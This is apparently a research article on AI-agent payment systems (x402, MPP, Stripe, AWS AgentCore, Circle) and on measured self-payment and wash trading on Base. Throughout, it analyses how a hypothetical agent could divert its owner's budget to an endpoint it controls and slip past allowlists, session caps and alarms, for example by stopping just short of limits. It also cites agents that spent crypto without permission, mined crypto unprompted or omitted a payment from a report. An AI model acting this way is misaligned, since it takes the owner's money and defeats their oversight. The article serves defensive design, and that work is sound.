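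Stripe no longer needs a separate address for each payment, although deposit mode remains available. In Stripe's current x402 guide, the seller creates a deposit address once, before any sale, and uses it as the payTo address for every request. Coinbase's facilitator settles the payment on Base. The seller's server then sends Stripe the transaction identifier, and Stripe records the sale as a PaymentIntent. Stripe's *MPP* also advises sellers to create an address, store it and reuse it for stablecoin payments on Tempo.

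Stripe can also charge a card through MPP. When the buyer's software receives a challenge, it asks Stripe for a Shared Payment Token, which lets one seller charge the customer's card within a spending limit and before an expiry date. The software sends this token to the seller as its credential, and the seller's server uses it to collect the money through Stripe. The minimum card charge is 50 cents, compared with one cent for stablecoins, so cards are unsuitable for the smallest purchases.

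### What Stripe requires from sellers

To accept stablecoins through Stripe, a seller opens a Stripe account and requests the "Stablecoins and Crypto" payment method. Stripe reviews the request, may ask for more details, and activates the method only after approving it. Stripe's *Machine payments* limits this to businesses in US states other than New York, though businesses in more than 30 other countries can request access by email. The guides don't list the questions Stripe asks or its reasons for refusing a seller. For MPP, the seller also needs a Stripe profile, which identifies the business to buyers' software.

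The same protocol can therefore lead to quite different sellers:

| How the seller is paid | What the seller needs | Who has reviewed the seller |
|---|---|---|
| MPP, directly on Tempo | A web server and a private key | No one |
| MPP, to a Stripe deposit address | A Stripe account, a profile and approval for stablecoins | Stripe |
| MPP, by Shared Payment Token | A Stripe account and a profile | Stripe |
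| x402, to a Stripe deposit address | A Stripe account, approval for stablecoins and a Coinbase developer account | Stripe |

Whether anyone knows who the seller is depends on who provides the account that receives the money, not on the open request format. Stripe can refuse to open an account, ask questions about a payment or close the account later. A seller who uses a private key on Tempo has no account provider that could do any of this.

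Stripe's involvement would make it considerably harder for an agent to pay itself. As with a card merchant account, someone would have to open a Stripe account for the agent, or the agent would need access to an existing one. If it used its owner's account, the fifty dollars would return to the owner, less any fees. To keep the money, the agent would need an account that its owner didn't control.

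Like card onboarding, however, the review doesn't establish that the buyer and seller are different people. Stripe's MPP guide even encourages some self-payment. It recommends that sellers test their endpoints in live mode as well as in a sandbox, and the testing tool can make payments with real money. Stripe therefore could not sensibly treat every self-payment as fraud.

The buyer also can't tell from an address whether Stripe is behind it. A Stripe deposit address on Tempo is an ordinary address, and a challenge that contains one has the same format as a challenge from a seller with a private key. An owner who wants the agent to buy only from sellers with Stripe accounts could set its payment software to use only Shared Payment Tokens, as long as the agent can't change that setting. The agent then couldn't buy anything that costs less than 50 cents, which includes most of the services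 that machine-to-machine payments are meant for.

### Deposit addresses and allowlists

Deposit mode causes a problem for an owner who uses an allowlist of wallet addresses. Stripe supplies the addresses when the seller creates the PaymentIntent, and Eco describes them as temporary. If each purchase gets a new address, the owner can't list it in advance, and the allowlist will block even honest sellers. Adding each address after a purchase doesn't help with the next one, and it could lose money, because Stripe can't automatically match or return a payment that reaches an address after the PaymentIntent has expired.

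One-time addresses also make the payment records harder to read. Twenty purchases from one seller could appear on the blockchain as payments to twenty recipients, so an owner checking whether an agent keeps paying the same address would find nothing unusual.

The owner's rule therefore has to name something more stable than a payment address, such as the seller's website. If the rule allows purchases from api.example.com, the payment address can change every time and the rule still works. This works only if the agent can't publish on that site or alter its replies. A hosting service where any customer can set up a page would be a poor choice, because the agent could become a customer and set up its own page.

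A rule could also allow payments only to sellers who have Stripe accounts. This ensures some company has reviewed the seller, but it permits a very large number of sellers, including any that an accomplice of the agent might run. Software can't enforce the rule by examining a deposit address, so in practice the owner would have to rely on Shared Payment Tokens. Requiring both a particular site and a Stripe account would be safer than requiring either alone.

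The reusable addresses in Stripe's current guides make an address allowlist practical again. But Stripe lets sellers create new addresses as often as they like, and a seller may have different addresses on different networks, so the owner would need to keep the list up to date. The owner should also get each address directly from the seller, because an agent that filled in its own allowlist could add an address it controls.

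## Who pays whom on x402: the payment records on Base

Most x402 payments settle on Base, where anyone can read them, so researchers can check how often the payer and the payee were the same party. The most thorough check so far is *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a census published in July 2026 by four researchers at universities in Hong Kong and mainland China. It counted 136,708,672 x402 payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, worth $44,121,384, an average of about 32 cents. More than a fifth went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop of wallets, and most of the others stayed within a group of linked wallets.

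### Picking x402 payments out of the ledger

Nothing in a blockchain transaction marks it as an x402 payment, because the seller's 402 reply and the buyer's second request travel over the web. The USDC contract logs an AuthorizationUsed event whenever it carries out an EIP-3009 signed transfer, the kind x402 relies on, but other applications use these transfers too. Base logged 140.3 million of these events in the 280 days, for transfers worth $772 million.

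x402 payments go through facilitators, so another approach is to look at who submitted the transaction. On its own, this works even worse, because the addresses that submitted at least one signed transfer also moved USDC for many other purposes. Their USDC transfers for all purposes total $42.3 billion.

The researchers therefore counted a payment only if it produced the event and a known x402 facilitator had submitted it. There is no official register of facilitators, so they merged lists from the data company Allium and x402scan, a public site that tracks x402 activity. The lists agreed on 29 of 30 facilitators, which together use 129 addresses. The combined rule keeps 97% of the signed transfers but less than 6% of their value, so the large signed transfers on Base are mostly not x402 payments.

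The event also includes the address whose key signed the transfer, and the researchers counted that address as the payer rather than the transaction's sender. They found 491,587 payers and 116,781 recipients on Base. Solana has no equivalent event, so they used a looser rule to count payments there. They found 49.5 million, worth $9.0 million, and left them out of the Base figures.

### Why most tests for fake trade fail

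Wash trading is trading with yourself to make a market look busy. Researchers have developed several ways to detect it on cryptocurrency exchanges and in the market for digital collectibles. Most of these methods depend on honest traders behaving like people, but on x402 an honest buyer may also be a bot.

| Usual sign of wash trading | Why an honest x402 buyer shows it too |
|---|---|
| Fast, regular trading around the clock | The buyer is software |
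| Identical, round or tiny amounts | Many sellers charge a fixed price per request, such as a tenth of a cent |
| Many wallets with one source of money | Companies that manage agents' wallets top them up from a single treasury |
| Prices out of line with the market | A plain USDC transfer has no market price to compare |

The remaining test is whether the money reaches anyone outside the payer's control. It can be ordinary for a company to fund 300 agent wallets from one treasury, and for those agents all to buy from the same shop. But if the shop then sends its takings back to that treasury, it has made a transfer that no sale requires.

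To apply this test, the researchers built a graph of transfers between addresses. It covered the x402 payments, the transfers that had funded the paying wallets, and later transfers out of the receiving wallets. They put two wallets in the same cluster if the wallets shared a funder that dealt almost exclusively with one operation, or if their addresses belonged to a batch with the same improbable ending, which suggests that someone generated them together.

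The researchers excluded exchanges and similar services from the clustering. Otherwise, two strangers who both withdrew USDC from the exchange Binance would be treated as partners because they share a funder.

### Three tiers of payment

Each payment then went into one of three tiers, depending on what the ledger could prove about its two ends.

| Tier | Test | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
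|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | Payer and payee are one address, or no money ever leaves their cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and payee are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer is in no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 29.09% |

The fictitious tier is the only one for which the researchers claim proof that payments were manufactured. An internal payment might come from a real customer. A company could hold wallets for many users and record their purchases as transfers between its own addresses, much as Stripe keeps internal ledger entries. Those transfers still wouldn't show independent parties trading with each other, which is what people usually take the x402 totals to mean.

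Some of the clustering may also be wrong. For each of the three largest internal clusters, the researchers had at least one sign besides shared funding, such as revenue returning to the funder or most of the payers starting on the same day. If every cluster without a second sign were actually a group of independent buyers, the fictitious and internal tiers together would still make up 72% of payments, down from 85%.

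Payments also look more concentrated when wallets are grouped by operator. The top 112 paying wallets account for just over half of all payments, but it takes only three operators to reach that share.

### The three wallets that paid themselves

A fifth of the payments in the Base record, 27,514,640 in all, went from an address to itself, which gains the payer nothing. Three wallets made 27,089,029 of these payments, or 98%.

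These wallets began paying themselves in mid-November 2025 and all stopped within the same two seconds on 28 November. If they ran continuously, each made about seven payments a second. Their first funds came from two exchanges, Binance and Gate. Either exchange may know whose account the money came from, but the ledger doesn't record it.

The value of these payments is even less informative than their number. The fully closed loops in the fictitious tier moved only about $0.8 million, so same-address payments must account for roughly $23 million of the tier's $23.9 million. A transfer from a wallet to itself leaves its balance unchanged, so someone could reach that total by sending the same few dollars repeatedly.

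The three wallets help explain how Coinbase's developers had counted 100 million payments by December 2025. Base recorded 64 million payments in November alone, and these wallets made 42% of them.

Some databases still count such payments as trade. Dune, a blockchain data platform, classifies agentic payments as business-to-business commerce, with "high" confidence. That label is based on the protocol the payment used, but it's easy to misread as a finding about who the payer and recipient were.

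### A loop with 337 wallets

Four clusters in the census were completely closed. Their receiving addresses took in $779,489 and sent nothing to outsiders. The largest cluster returned all of its $422,064 to the wallet that had funded its customers.

The best-documented loop leaks slightly, so it falls in the internal tier. The census calls it lnpay, because the receiving address appears in a public catalogue under the domain pay.lnpay.ai. It worked like this:

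1. A funding wallet put in 10,000 USDC and supplied 337 paying wallets in identical amounts of 40 or 50 USDC.
2. The 337 wallets made 31,551,433 payments to one receiving address. These came to $415,765, or about 1.3 cents each.
3. The receiving address sent $408,848 of this, or 98.34%, back to the funding wallet.

If the loop held only the first $10,000, that money went round about 42 times. The remaining $6,917 left the cluster, which is why the researchers didn't call the payments fictitious. The paying wallets also received $1,261,430 in x402 payments, all but $314 of it from one another.

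A single operation produced 23% of all x402 payments on Base at a cost of at most $6,917. The researchers draw no conclusion about its motives or whether it has real customers off the blockchain, and no one can determine either from these records.

Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, had the same difficulty on Polygon. It examined 2.1 million x402 transactions from the second half of January 2026 and found that 30 new wallets had made 92% of them. Nearly all the transactions sent exactly one cent to a single address, which belongs to AIsa, a platform that sells data to agents. The census's reference list gives the lnpay site's title as "AIsa Payment Gateway", so lnpay and AIsa may be connected. Each wallet made between 3,771 and 3,860 payments a day, and activity collapsed on 1 February.

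Four Pillars thought this could be either a large test by real agents or an attempt to inflate the figures, and left the question open. But it looked only at amounts and timing, and honest bots show the same patterns. Tracing where the 30 wallets got their money, and where it went after they paid it out, would have been more informative.

### A quarter of a cent, paid by someone else

Reproducing all the payments in the census would cost about $355,583 in network fees. Per payment, that is

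$355,583 ÷ 136,708,672 = $0.0026, or about a quarter of a cent.

The estimate of $96,000 to $554,000 is rough. It multiplies the average computing cost of 39 transactions sampled in June 2026 by the number of payments, using the range of ether prices over the period. A second estimate, based on 612 transactions sampled across facilitators and months, is $142,996, or about a tenth of a cent per payment. The second is probably closer because it gives proper weight to the months with the most payments, when fees were lower.

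The facilitators paid these fees, so an operator paying itself could get its money back while the facilitator covered the fees. Coinbase's facilitator handled 64% of the payments and presumably bore most of the cost. On the higher estimate, facilitators spent about $82,000 submitting lnpay's payments.

Some services and token issuers also stood to gain from inflated payment counts. x402scan ranks services by the number of completed payments, and some projects have issued tokens whose appeal depends on x402 looking busy. Between October and December 2025, the number of paying wallets on Base fell from 175,234 to 46,791 while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920, although growing demand would normally bring in more buyers.

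On 1 January 2026 Coinbase began charging a fee for each payment, and the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop in the series. Some of the big operators were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain the whole drop. Still, a lot of the earlier use seems to have depended on the service being free.

The agent with $50 would need 5,000 payments to send itself the money one cent at a time. By the two estimates, the network fees would total between $5 and $13, and the agent wouldn't pay them.

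### How much could be independent trade

The census can only put an upper limit on honest x402 trade. Excluding the fictitious tier, which is certainly not trade, leaves at most $20.3 million, or 46% of the total. Excluding the internal tier as well lowers the limit to $12.8 million.

The lower limit counts only payments to sellers in the Bazaar, a catalogue that Coinbase runs so that agents can find paid endpoints. Of the $12.8 million in unattributed payments, $187,861 went to a seller listed there. The rest went to addresses with no public name, which could be private services or ordinary wallets. The lower limit could still be slightly too high, because the graph could have missed a link between a buyer and a listed seller.

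The Bazaar is smaller than its listing count suggests. In June 2026 it had 25,411 listings, and 25,163 of them accepted payment on Base, but these used only 811 receiving addresses. Two sites that generate listings from templates, lowpaymentfee.com and orbisapi.com, accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 in total. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had received at least $10. The median amount received by the 624 was $3.96. Only 474 of the 910 websites behind the listings answered a single unpaid request with a valid request for payment.

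The "upto" scheme was barely in use. It appeared in 259 listings, 185 of them from one address that had never made or received a payment on Base.

The number of endpoints in the catalogue has kept growing. On 3 July, x402station (2026), a monitoring site, listed 102,793 Bazaar endpoints with about 661,000 claimed calls over the previous 30 days, or roughly six per endpoint. It marked 19 endpoints as suspect, and these had 13.4% of the claimed calls.

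Some of the payments reflect real demand. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* mentions Firecrawl, which charges a cent per query to collect the contents of web pages, and a service that looks up sales leads for a few cents. Levine bought the data for the article from Allium's x402 endpoint for $0.47. He is a partner at the venture firm a16z crypto and has good reason to want this market to look big, which makes his low figures for it more believable.

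The researchers also tried to judge the unattributed payers by their behaviour. Seven people labelled a sample of 500 payers, and statistical models trained on those labels classed 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. I am tempted to ignore this number, and the researchers kept it out of their main results, because the labellers could easily have mistaken an honest agent for a fake one.

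An analysis of daily rhythm scored each busy payer from zero upwards by how much its activity rose and fell over 24 hours. Payers of Bazaar sellers outside the known clusters had a median score of 0.79, compared with 0.08 for fictitious payers. The real customers therefore seem to follow people's waking hours, and many may be people or agents that work when people ask them to.

### Two other measurements

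Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, set out to measure how much x402 trade comes from agents. He works at TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, and his figures from September cover Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. In that time known facilitators settled $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions. He removed three kinds of payment:

- payments from an address to itself
- bulk flows that came from only one or two payers
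- payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers

This left $25.6 million. Hodge then applied two tests for whether a payer could be an agent. The permissive test required payments that averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. The strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and required the payer either to have paid more than one seller or to appear in a public register of agents, where most entries are unverified claims. The agents' share of the $25.6 million was 7.5% (about $1.9 million) under the permissive test and 0.6% (about $150,000) under the strict one.

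Under these tests, an agent that buys the same weather report every hour looks like an ordinary script, as Hodge acknowledges, so the true share could be higher. An agent that paid its own endpoint one cent at a time wouldn't count as an agent either.

Lucas Shin, an analyst at the blockchain analytics company Artemis, designed its filter for wash trading. According to Levine, the filter flags wallets that repeatedly trade with themselves or pass money around in a cycle. Four Pillars says Artemis keeps the detailed rules secret so that projects can't design payments to evade them. That's reasonable, but it means outsiders can't check the results. Over the 91 days to 7 February 2026, the filter classed an average of 64% of transactions as "gamed", and 90% on the worst day.

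Levine compares three figures for the same 30-day period, which ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* gives as 5 February to 7 March 2026. Bloomberg reported $24 million in payments by AI agents, using data from x402.org. Allium found about $3 million on the blockchain. After Artemis applied its filter, $1.6 million remained.

### Why the figures disagree

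| Measurement | Coverage | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* | Base, 280 days to 23 June 2026 | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million possibly independent |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million, of which $0.15 million to $1.9 million plausibly from agents |
| Artemis, as Levine reports it | 30 days to 7 March 2026 | About $3 million | $1.6 million |

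Much of the disagreement comes from deciding what counts as an x402 payment, before any filtering. CryptoRank's *Analysts temper hype on x402, agentic AI commerce growth* reports a December 2025 analysis that put x402's volume at over $335 million, mostly on Base. The census found $44 million on Base over a longer period. Deciding what counts also reduced Bloomberg's $24 million to $3 million, before anyone had looked for wash trading.

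Artemis's own estimates have also changed. Its December analysis flagged 81% of the volume, which would leave about $64 million. A few months later, a joint report from Visa and Artemis put adjusted volume since May 2025 at $15.0 million. Artemis keeps revising its filter, so the change may be an improvement, but the two figures can't both be correct if they measure the same volume.

The remaining differences come from how each filter treats linked wallets. Hodge's screens, as he describes them, would not remove lnpay, because its payers and payee have different addresses and it has more than ten buyers (337). The census puts the same payments in the internal tier because the researchers looked up where the buyers' money had come from. But Hodge's ten-buyer rule also removes honest sellers who are just starting out, which the census would not do.

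A smaller project, x402watch, publishes its rules in full. Its *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026) gives every buyer one of eight labels, including "self-test" for operators trying out their own endpoints. Under one rule, a buyer gets this label if the seller had no more than three buyers in its first week and the buyer paid for most of the seller's services within 48 hours. The filter doesn't yet check whether the buyer's money came from the seller, although the project plans to add this. On 2 May 2026, the project's *Wash Report* (2026) classed 277 of 2,476 active buyers as self-testers, nearly twice as many as it suspected of wash trading, and counted 48.9% of the volume as real.

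That is close to Hodge, whose screens left 49% of the value, and to the census's ceiling of 46%. I wouldn't read much into the agreement, since the three methods remove different payments, but any of them would cut the headline volume roughly in half.

### An operator's money and an owner's money

The census shows that self-payment on x402 is cheap and common, and that investigators can trace much of it afterwards. The self-payers it describes are mostly operators moving their own money to raise a count, and the researchers caught them because they wanted that money back.

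An agent that diverted its budget would leave a different trail. If the company put the same fifty dollars in the agent's wallet, the agent could pay it to a new address that it controls. The new address needs no funds of its own, so no earlier transfer would link it to the agent or the company. The money wouldn't go back to the company. Under the census's rules, these payments would most likely be unattributed, like the honest purchases.

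The company would be more likely than the researchers to notice, because it knows which wallets are its own and can read its agent's logs. It could also look up the payee's other customers on the blockchain. A payee with no other customers would be worth a closer look, but that alone would not be proof, because the typical Bazaar seller has earned less than four dollars. If the agent later sent the money back to its paying wallet or spent it from the receiving address, those transfers would also be public.

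x402station's rules include one that would fit. It treats an endpoint as suspect if it has 1,000 or more calls in 30 days from no more than two payers, and the agent's 5,000 one-cent purchases would all come from a single payer. But x402station only checks endpoints in the Bazaar. An agent has no reason to advertise an endpoint when it is the only intended customer.

Ordinary financial monitoring would also work poorly. Hodge points out that agents' payments are too small to trigger most value limits and so numerous that they exceed most count limits. A company would do better to track the total paid to each payee.

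None of the studies and reports above documents an AI agent that diverted its owner's budget to an endpoint it controlled. The nearest cases differ somewhat. Fortune (2026) relayed a claim by a research team affiliated with Alibaba that its agent had started mining cryptocurrency unprompted. If the claim is right, that agent took computing power, which its owner also pays for, but not money from a payment budget. As far as Ofonagoro's report shows, the OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission only overspent.

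The lack of a case is weak evidence that agents don't do this. Hodge estimates that agents move only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402, so there has been very little to divert. The ledger doesn't show whether a payment came from an agent or a script, and a company that lost fifty dollars this way might not notice or care to publish it.

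## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments: spending limits by session

An owner who might never notice a diverted payment can still limit in advance how much an agent spends. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, provides such a limit in AgentCore payments, part of its platform for building and running AI agents. The service arranges an agent's x402 and MPP payments until the agent has spent a set amount or a set time has passed. The limit covers only the amount and the time, so an agent could still pay all of the money to itself.

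### From wallet to signed payment

A developer first creates a payment manager, the AWS record that holds the rest of the payment set-up, and connects it to a wallet provider, either Coinbase or Stripe's Privy. The wallet belongs to the end user and holds the stablecoins the agent will spend. In AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start*, the user follows a link to top up the wallet by card, bank transfer or crypto transfer, and separately gives the agent permission to sign payments. The developer then opens a payment session with an expiry time and, optionally, a maximum spend.

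When the agent requests a paid web page and receives a 402 reply, payment software attached to the agent passes the seller's terms to AgentCore, along with identifiers for the wallet and the session. AgentCore compares the price with the session's remaining budget. If the price fits, AgentCore deducts it and uses a short-lived token to have the wallet provider sign the payment. The software then repeats the request with the signature attached. If signing fails, AgentCore restores the deducted amount.

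In AWS's sample agent, the software handles payment automatically, so the language model never has to assess whether a page is worth its price. Such an agent would only need to visit its own endpoint to pay itself.

AWS's *ProcessPayment* lists only one possible status for a successful call, "PROOF_GENERATED", which means that the service has produced a signed payment. The response has no field for what the seller delivered, so the session's budget measures signed payments, regardless of what the agent received.

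### Why the limit is outside the model

AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, a post from the preview period, explains why writing "spend no more than $100" in an agent's instructions isn't enough. The model may misread a seller's reply as authorisation to spend, pay twice because of an unexpected retry, or fall for prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or a tool's output and the model follows it as an instruction. AgentCore checks the spending limit with ordinary code running on AWS's side, and no text the model reads can change the result.

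The check also depends on keeping the wallet's keys away from the agent. With AgentCore, the agent never holds those keys or the developer's credentials for the wallet provider, so it can't get a payment signed without passing the check. The session limit applies only to the connected wallet, not to any other wallet whose private key the agent has.

### The general release of August 2026

AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced the preview on 7 May, when the service supported only x402. General release followed on 18 August, and AWS's *AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists four additions:

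- Quick Create, which sets up a developer's Coinbase credentials from inside AgentCore
- payments through MPP
- x402's "upto" scheme, in which the buyer signs a maximum price
- a curated selection of endpoints from Coinbase's Bazaar catalogue

None of these controls restricts whom an agent can pay. With MPP support, the same agent can now also buy from MPP sellers without new code, and some of those sellers have no identity beyond a private key.

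Agents use the curated catalogue to find sellers, but they can still pay sellers outside it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* lists the selection criteria as "social proof", detailed metadata, good descriptions and availability, none of which establishes who runs an endpoint. If social proof includes the number of payments, an operator could improve its standing by paying itself, as operators have done on Base.

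### One hundred dollars in an hour

The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* sets a maximum of 100.00 USD and an expiry time of 60 minutes. At one cent a call, the agent can make

$100 ÷ $0.01 = 10,000 calls,

or nearly three a second for the whole hour. AgentCore refuses call 10,001, and it refuses any call after the hour is up, even if most of the money is unspent.

The agent could send all 10,000 calls to one endpoint that it controls. The three wallets that paid themselves on Base each made about seven payments a second, and at that rate 10,000 payments take 24 minutes. The agent could also price its own page at $100 and buy it once, because the session doesn't cap individual payments.

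AWS's *CreatePaymentSession* request has no field for a payee, a website or a purpose. It requires an expiry time of 15 to 480 minutes, but the maximum spend is optional. Without a maximum, an agent can spend whatever is in the wallet until the session expires.

Constellation Research's *AWS launches Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, an analyst's report on the preview, mentions spending limits for each agent as well as each session. The API reference doesn't show a limit for each agent. AWS's *SessionLimits* contains only a maximum for the session, and the agent's name on a request is used only for monitoring.

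### Sessions, wallets and agents

The $100 is the most an agent can divert in one session. Over a longer period, with several agents, two totals matter:

largest loss = the smaller of (all session maximums added together) and (all the money in the wallets, including top-ups).

Opening more sessions raises the first total, and adding or topping up wallets raises the second. The following table applies this to one day, with $100 sessions, $1,000 in each wallet, no top-ups, and one session open at a time per agent.

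| Arrangement | Session maximums | Money in wallets | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one session | $100 | $1,000 | $100 |
| One agent, a new session every hour | $2,400 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 agents sharing a wallet, a new session each every hour | $48,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20 agents with a wallet each, a new session each every hour | $48,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Constellation Research notes that developers can set up a wallet once and reuse it across agents. Sharing a wallet helps keep total spending down, but one agent could use up money meant for the others.

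If a program renews sessions automatically, short sessions allow more spending than long ones with the same limit. Eight-hour sessions with a $100 limit, opened back to back, allow $300 a day, while fifteen-minute sessions with that limit allow $9,600.

A large company could run far more than 20 agents. By default, AWS allows an account 5,000 active agent sessions in each of its Northern Virginia and Oregon regions. That quota applies to running agents, not payment sessions, but if each agent had one payment session with a $100 spending limit, the limits would total $500,000 per region.

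### Who may open a session

These sums are correct only if the owner decides how many sessions there are. If an agent can open its own sessions, the session maximum does little to limit total spending, and the only remaining limit is the money in the wallet.

AWS divides the permissions among roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on. In AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments*, the management role can create wallets and sessions, but its policy explicitly denies it the right to pay. The payment role can pay and can look up the session and the wallet's balance, but it can't open a session. Three other roles cover administration, stored credentials and the Coinbase subscription.

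As AWS defines the roles, no single one can both raise a budget and spend it, as the guardrails post states, but customers assign the permissions themselves. AWS warns that a role with both rights could bypass the limits by opening new sessions with bigger budgets.

AWS documents no operation for raising the limit of an open session, so anyone who needs more money has to open another. The AWS quick start recommends this when a budget runs out. That is sensible advice for a developer testing an agent, but if a program follows it automatically, the limit caps only the spending in each session, not the total.

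AWS's command-line tool can also open or reuse sessions automatically, with a default limit of $5 in the quick start's example. The owner should check who can run that command, and how often, before relying on the $5 limit.

An AI system that sets up the service can have the same power. AWS publishes a "skill", a set of instructions that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can follow to create the payment manager, the wallet and the session. The process pauses for a person to connect the wallet provider, and again to authorise and fund the wallet, but not to approve the session's limit. A company that uses the skill should make sure the agent that later spends the money doesn't inherit the setup agent's permissions.

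The payment role can look up balances, which helps an honest agent plan its purchases. This access would also let a dishonest agent stop just short of the limit and avoid a refused payment that might lead someone to look at its spending.

### Where an owner can restrict payees

The AWS guardrails post recommends controlling what an agent buys by putting paid endpoints behind AgentCore Gateway, a service through which agents call tools. Another service, Policy, allows or refuses each call through the gateway based on the agent's identity, the tool's name and the parameters. For example, a company could let its research agent call only a market-data tool.

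That would stop an agent from paying its own endpoint if the agent can't add tools to the gateway and has no other way to make paid requests. But AWS's sample agent also has a general tool for requesting web addresses, and the payment software pays when one of them returns code 402. Policy doesn't check requests that don't pass through the gateway.

Even behind the gateway, the rule applies to the tool, not to the wallet that receives the money. An x402 seller can change its payTo address from one request to the next, and AWS documents no list of allowed addresses, which Circle offers for its agent wallets. A developer could add one, because the seller's terms, including the payTo address, pass through the developer's software before the call to AgentCore. The software could stop before that call if the address is not on the list. This works only if the agent cannot change that software or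 call the payment service directly.

### What the logs record

AgentCore can produce a trace, a record of a single operation, for every payment. According to AWS's *Observability with Amazon CloudWatch*, each trace includes the amount, the remaining budget and the payee's wallet address. The service writes these records itself, so an agent can't leave out a payment the way the OpenAI research agent did when it reported on its work. The owner first has to choose a destination for the logs and turn on the traces, although the guardrails post describes the logging as automatic.

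The ready-made spending figures are less helpful for detecting self-payment because an owner can break them down by payment manager, wallet connection, agent and currency, but not by payee. If one payee address received nine-tenths of an agent's spending, the totals would look normal, and the owner would have to add up the individual payment traces to notice. The traces also have no field for the web address of the purchase, so the owner would need to get it from the agent's other activity records.

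AWS suggests alarms for errors and for unusually fast spending. An agent that paid itself a few cents at a time would set off neither, since its payments would succeed and its spending would be slow.

### Caps at Coinbase and Cloudflare

Coinbase's *Agentic Wallets* describes a separate product that caps spending per transaction and per session. Coinbase keeps the keys in its own systems and screens transactions for known risks.

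Cloudflare's version gives the account's owner more control. In *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*, Papper explains that the owner holds an Account Wallet, creates Virtual Wallets for agents, and can give each one an allowance, a maximum transaction size and an allowlist. When Papper wrote, customers could reserve a wallet name but couldn't yet spend, so these controls were still planned. InfoQ described the spending controls as applying only to single payments, but an allowance like the one Papper describes would also cap the total of a series.

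| Service | Cap per payment | Cap per session | Cap per owner or period | Limits on payees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore payments | None documented | Optional maximum, with a compulsory expiry time | None documented | Limits on paid tools, through Gateway and Policy |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | Yes | Yes | None listed | Screening for high-risk transactions |
| Cloudflare Virtual Wallets, as announced | Yes | None listed | Allowance, within a maximum set by the account's owner | Allowlist |

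With a cap of one dollar on each payment, an agent would need 100 payments to send itself $100, which creates more records and gives the owner more time to notice.

An allowance over a period avoids the problem of repeated sessions. Papper gives the example of $100 a week for each employee's AI use. With that allowance, 50 employees could spend at most $5,000 a week, however often their agents start and stop. The balance of the Account Wallet can limit the total further.

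Anyone who exceeds a limit can ask an authorised person for an override. Requiring that person's approval is a better safeguard than letting a program open the next session by itself, but only if the person checks where the money went. A request for another $100 of market data would look the same whether the first $100 went to a data company or to the agent.

### Whether small budgets are enough

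A budget limits how much an owner can lose through self-payment, but it doesn't control where the money goes or what the owner receives for it. Papper argues that small budgets make this risk tolerable, because an owner can worry less about an agent with $10 than about one with $1,000, and $10 is plenty for trying services that cost a few cents. He is right about a single agent whose sessions a person opens by hand, since investigating a missing $10 would cost more than $10. The agent also couldn't do much with the money. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 spent $2.20 per question on its own computation, so $10 would cover fewer than five questions.

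The argument is much weaker for a company with many agents and automatic renewals. Twenty agents that each start a new $10 session every hour could divert up to $4,800 a day. They would use 175,200 sessions a year, so to keep the possible annual loss to $1,000, the company would have to cap each session at about half a cent, too little to pay for a one-cent call. It would do better to put no more than $1,000 a year into the wallets and use the session limits to stop any one agent from taking it all at once.

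The AWS guardrails post recommends starting with a small budget and raising it "as the agent proves itself in production". But an agent that paid itself would score very well on AWS's ready-made dashboards, which include the success rate and average value of its payments. It controls the seller, so it could make nearly every payment go through at an ordinary price. Before raising a limit, an owner should check a sample of the payees and what the agent did with the data it bought from them.

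## Circle agent wallets: rules about who may be paid

AWS's AgentCore payments limits how much an agent spends but not whom it pays. Circle, which issues USDC, lets an owner control both. It released its agent wallets in May as part of a set of tools for agents that buy from x402 services (Circle, 2026). An owner can list the addresses a wallet may pay, and Circle refuses transfers to any other address.

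The owner logs in with an email address and a one-time code. The login lasts 28 days, during which the agent operates the wallet through Circle's command-line program. Circle's system splits the private key into two shares, requires both for signing, and exposes neither to the agent.

The command-line program runs on the agent's side, so it matters whether the program or Circle enforces the rules. According to skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), a file of instructions for AI agents, the program enforces the caps. But according to the current policy page, Circle itself rejects requests that break a rule, and Circle placed the check "at the wallet layer" when it announced the product. If Circle does enforce the rules, an agent couldn't get around them by altering the program.

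### Four caps and a default

A transfer limit caps spending per transaction, day, week and month. Circle requires all four caps, and none may be smaller than the one before it. The periods are rolling, so an agent can't spend one day's allowance just before midnight and another just after.

If the owner sets no limit, the wallet can move 100 USDC a month. AgentCore has no such default.

An owner can set a limit for one blockchain, for all the supported Ethereum-type blockchains together, or both. If both apply, the lower limit counts. With a limit of 50 USDC a month overall and 20 on Base, the agent could spend 20 on Base and the other 30 elsewhere.

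The caps count only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin. The wallet can also hold other tokens, such as ether, so an owner who relies on the caps should keep the money in those two. When the wallet approves another address to spend its tokens, the full approved amount counts toward the caps immediately, even if that address never spends it.

### Recipient rules and contract rules

To send USDC, a wallet calls the USDC contract and tells it which address to pay. Circle has one rule for the contract's address and another for the recipient's.

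| | Recipient rule | Contract rule |
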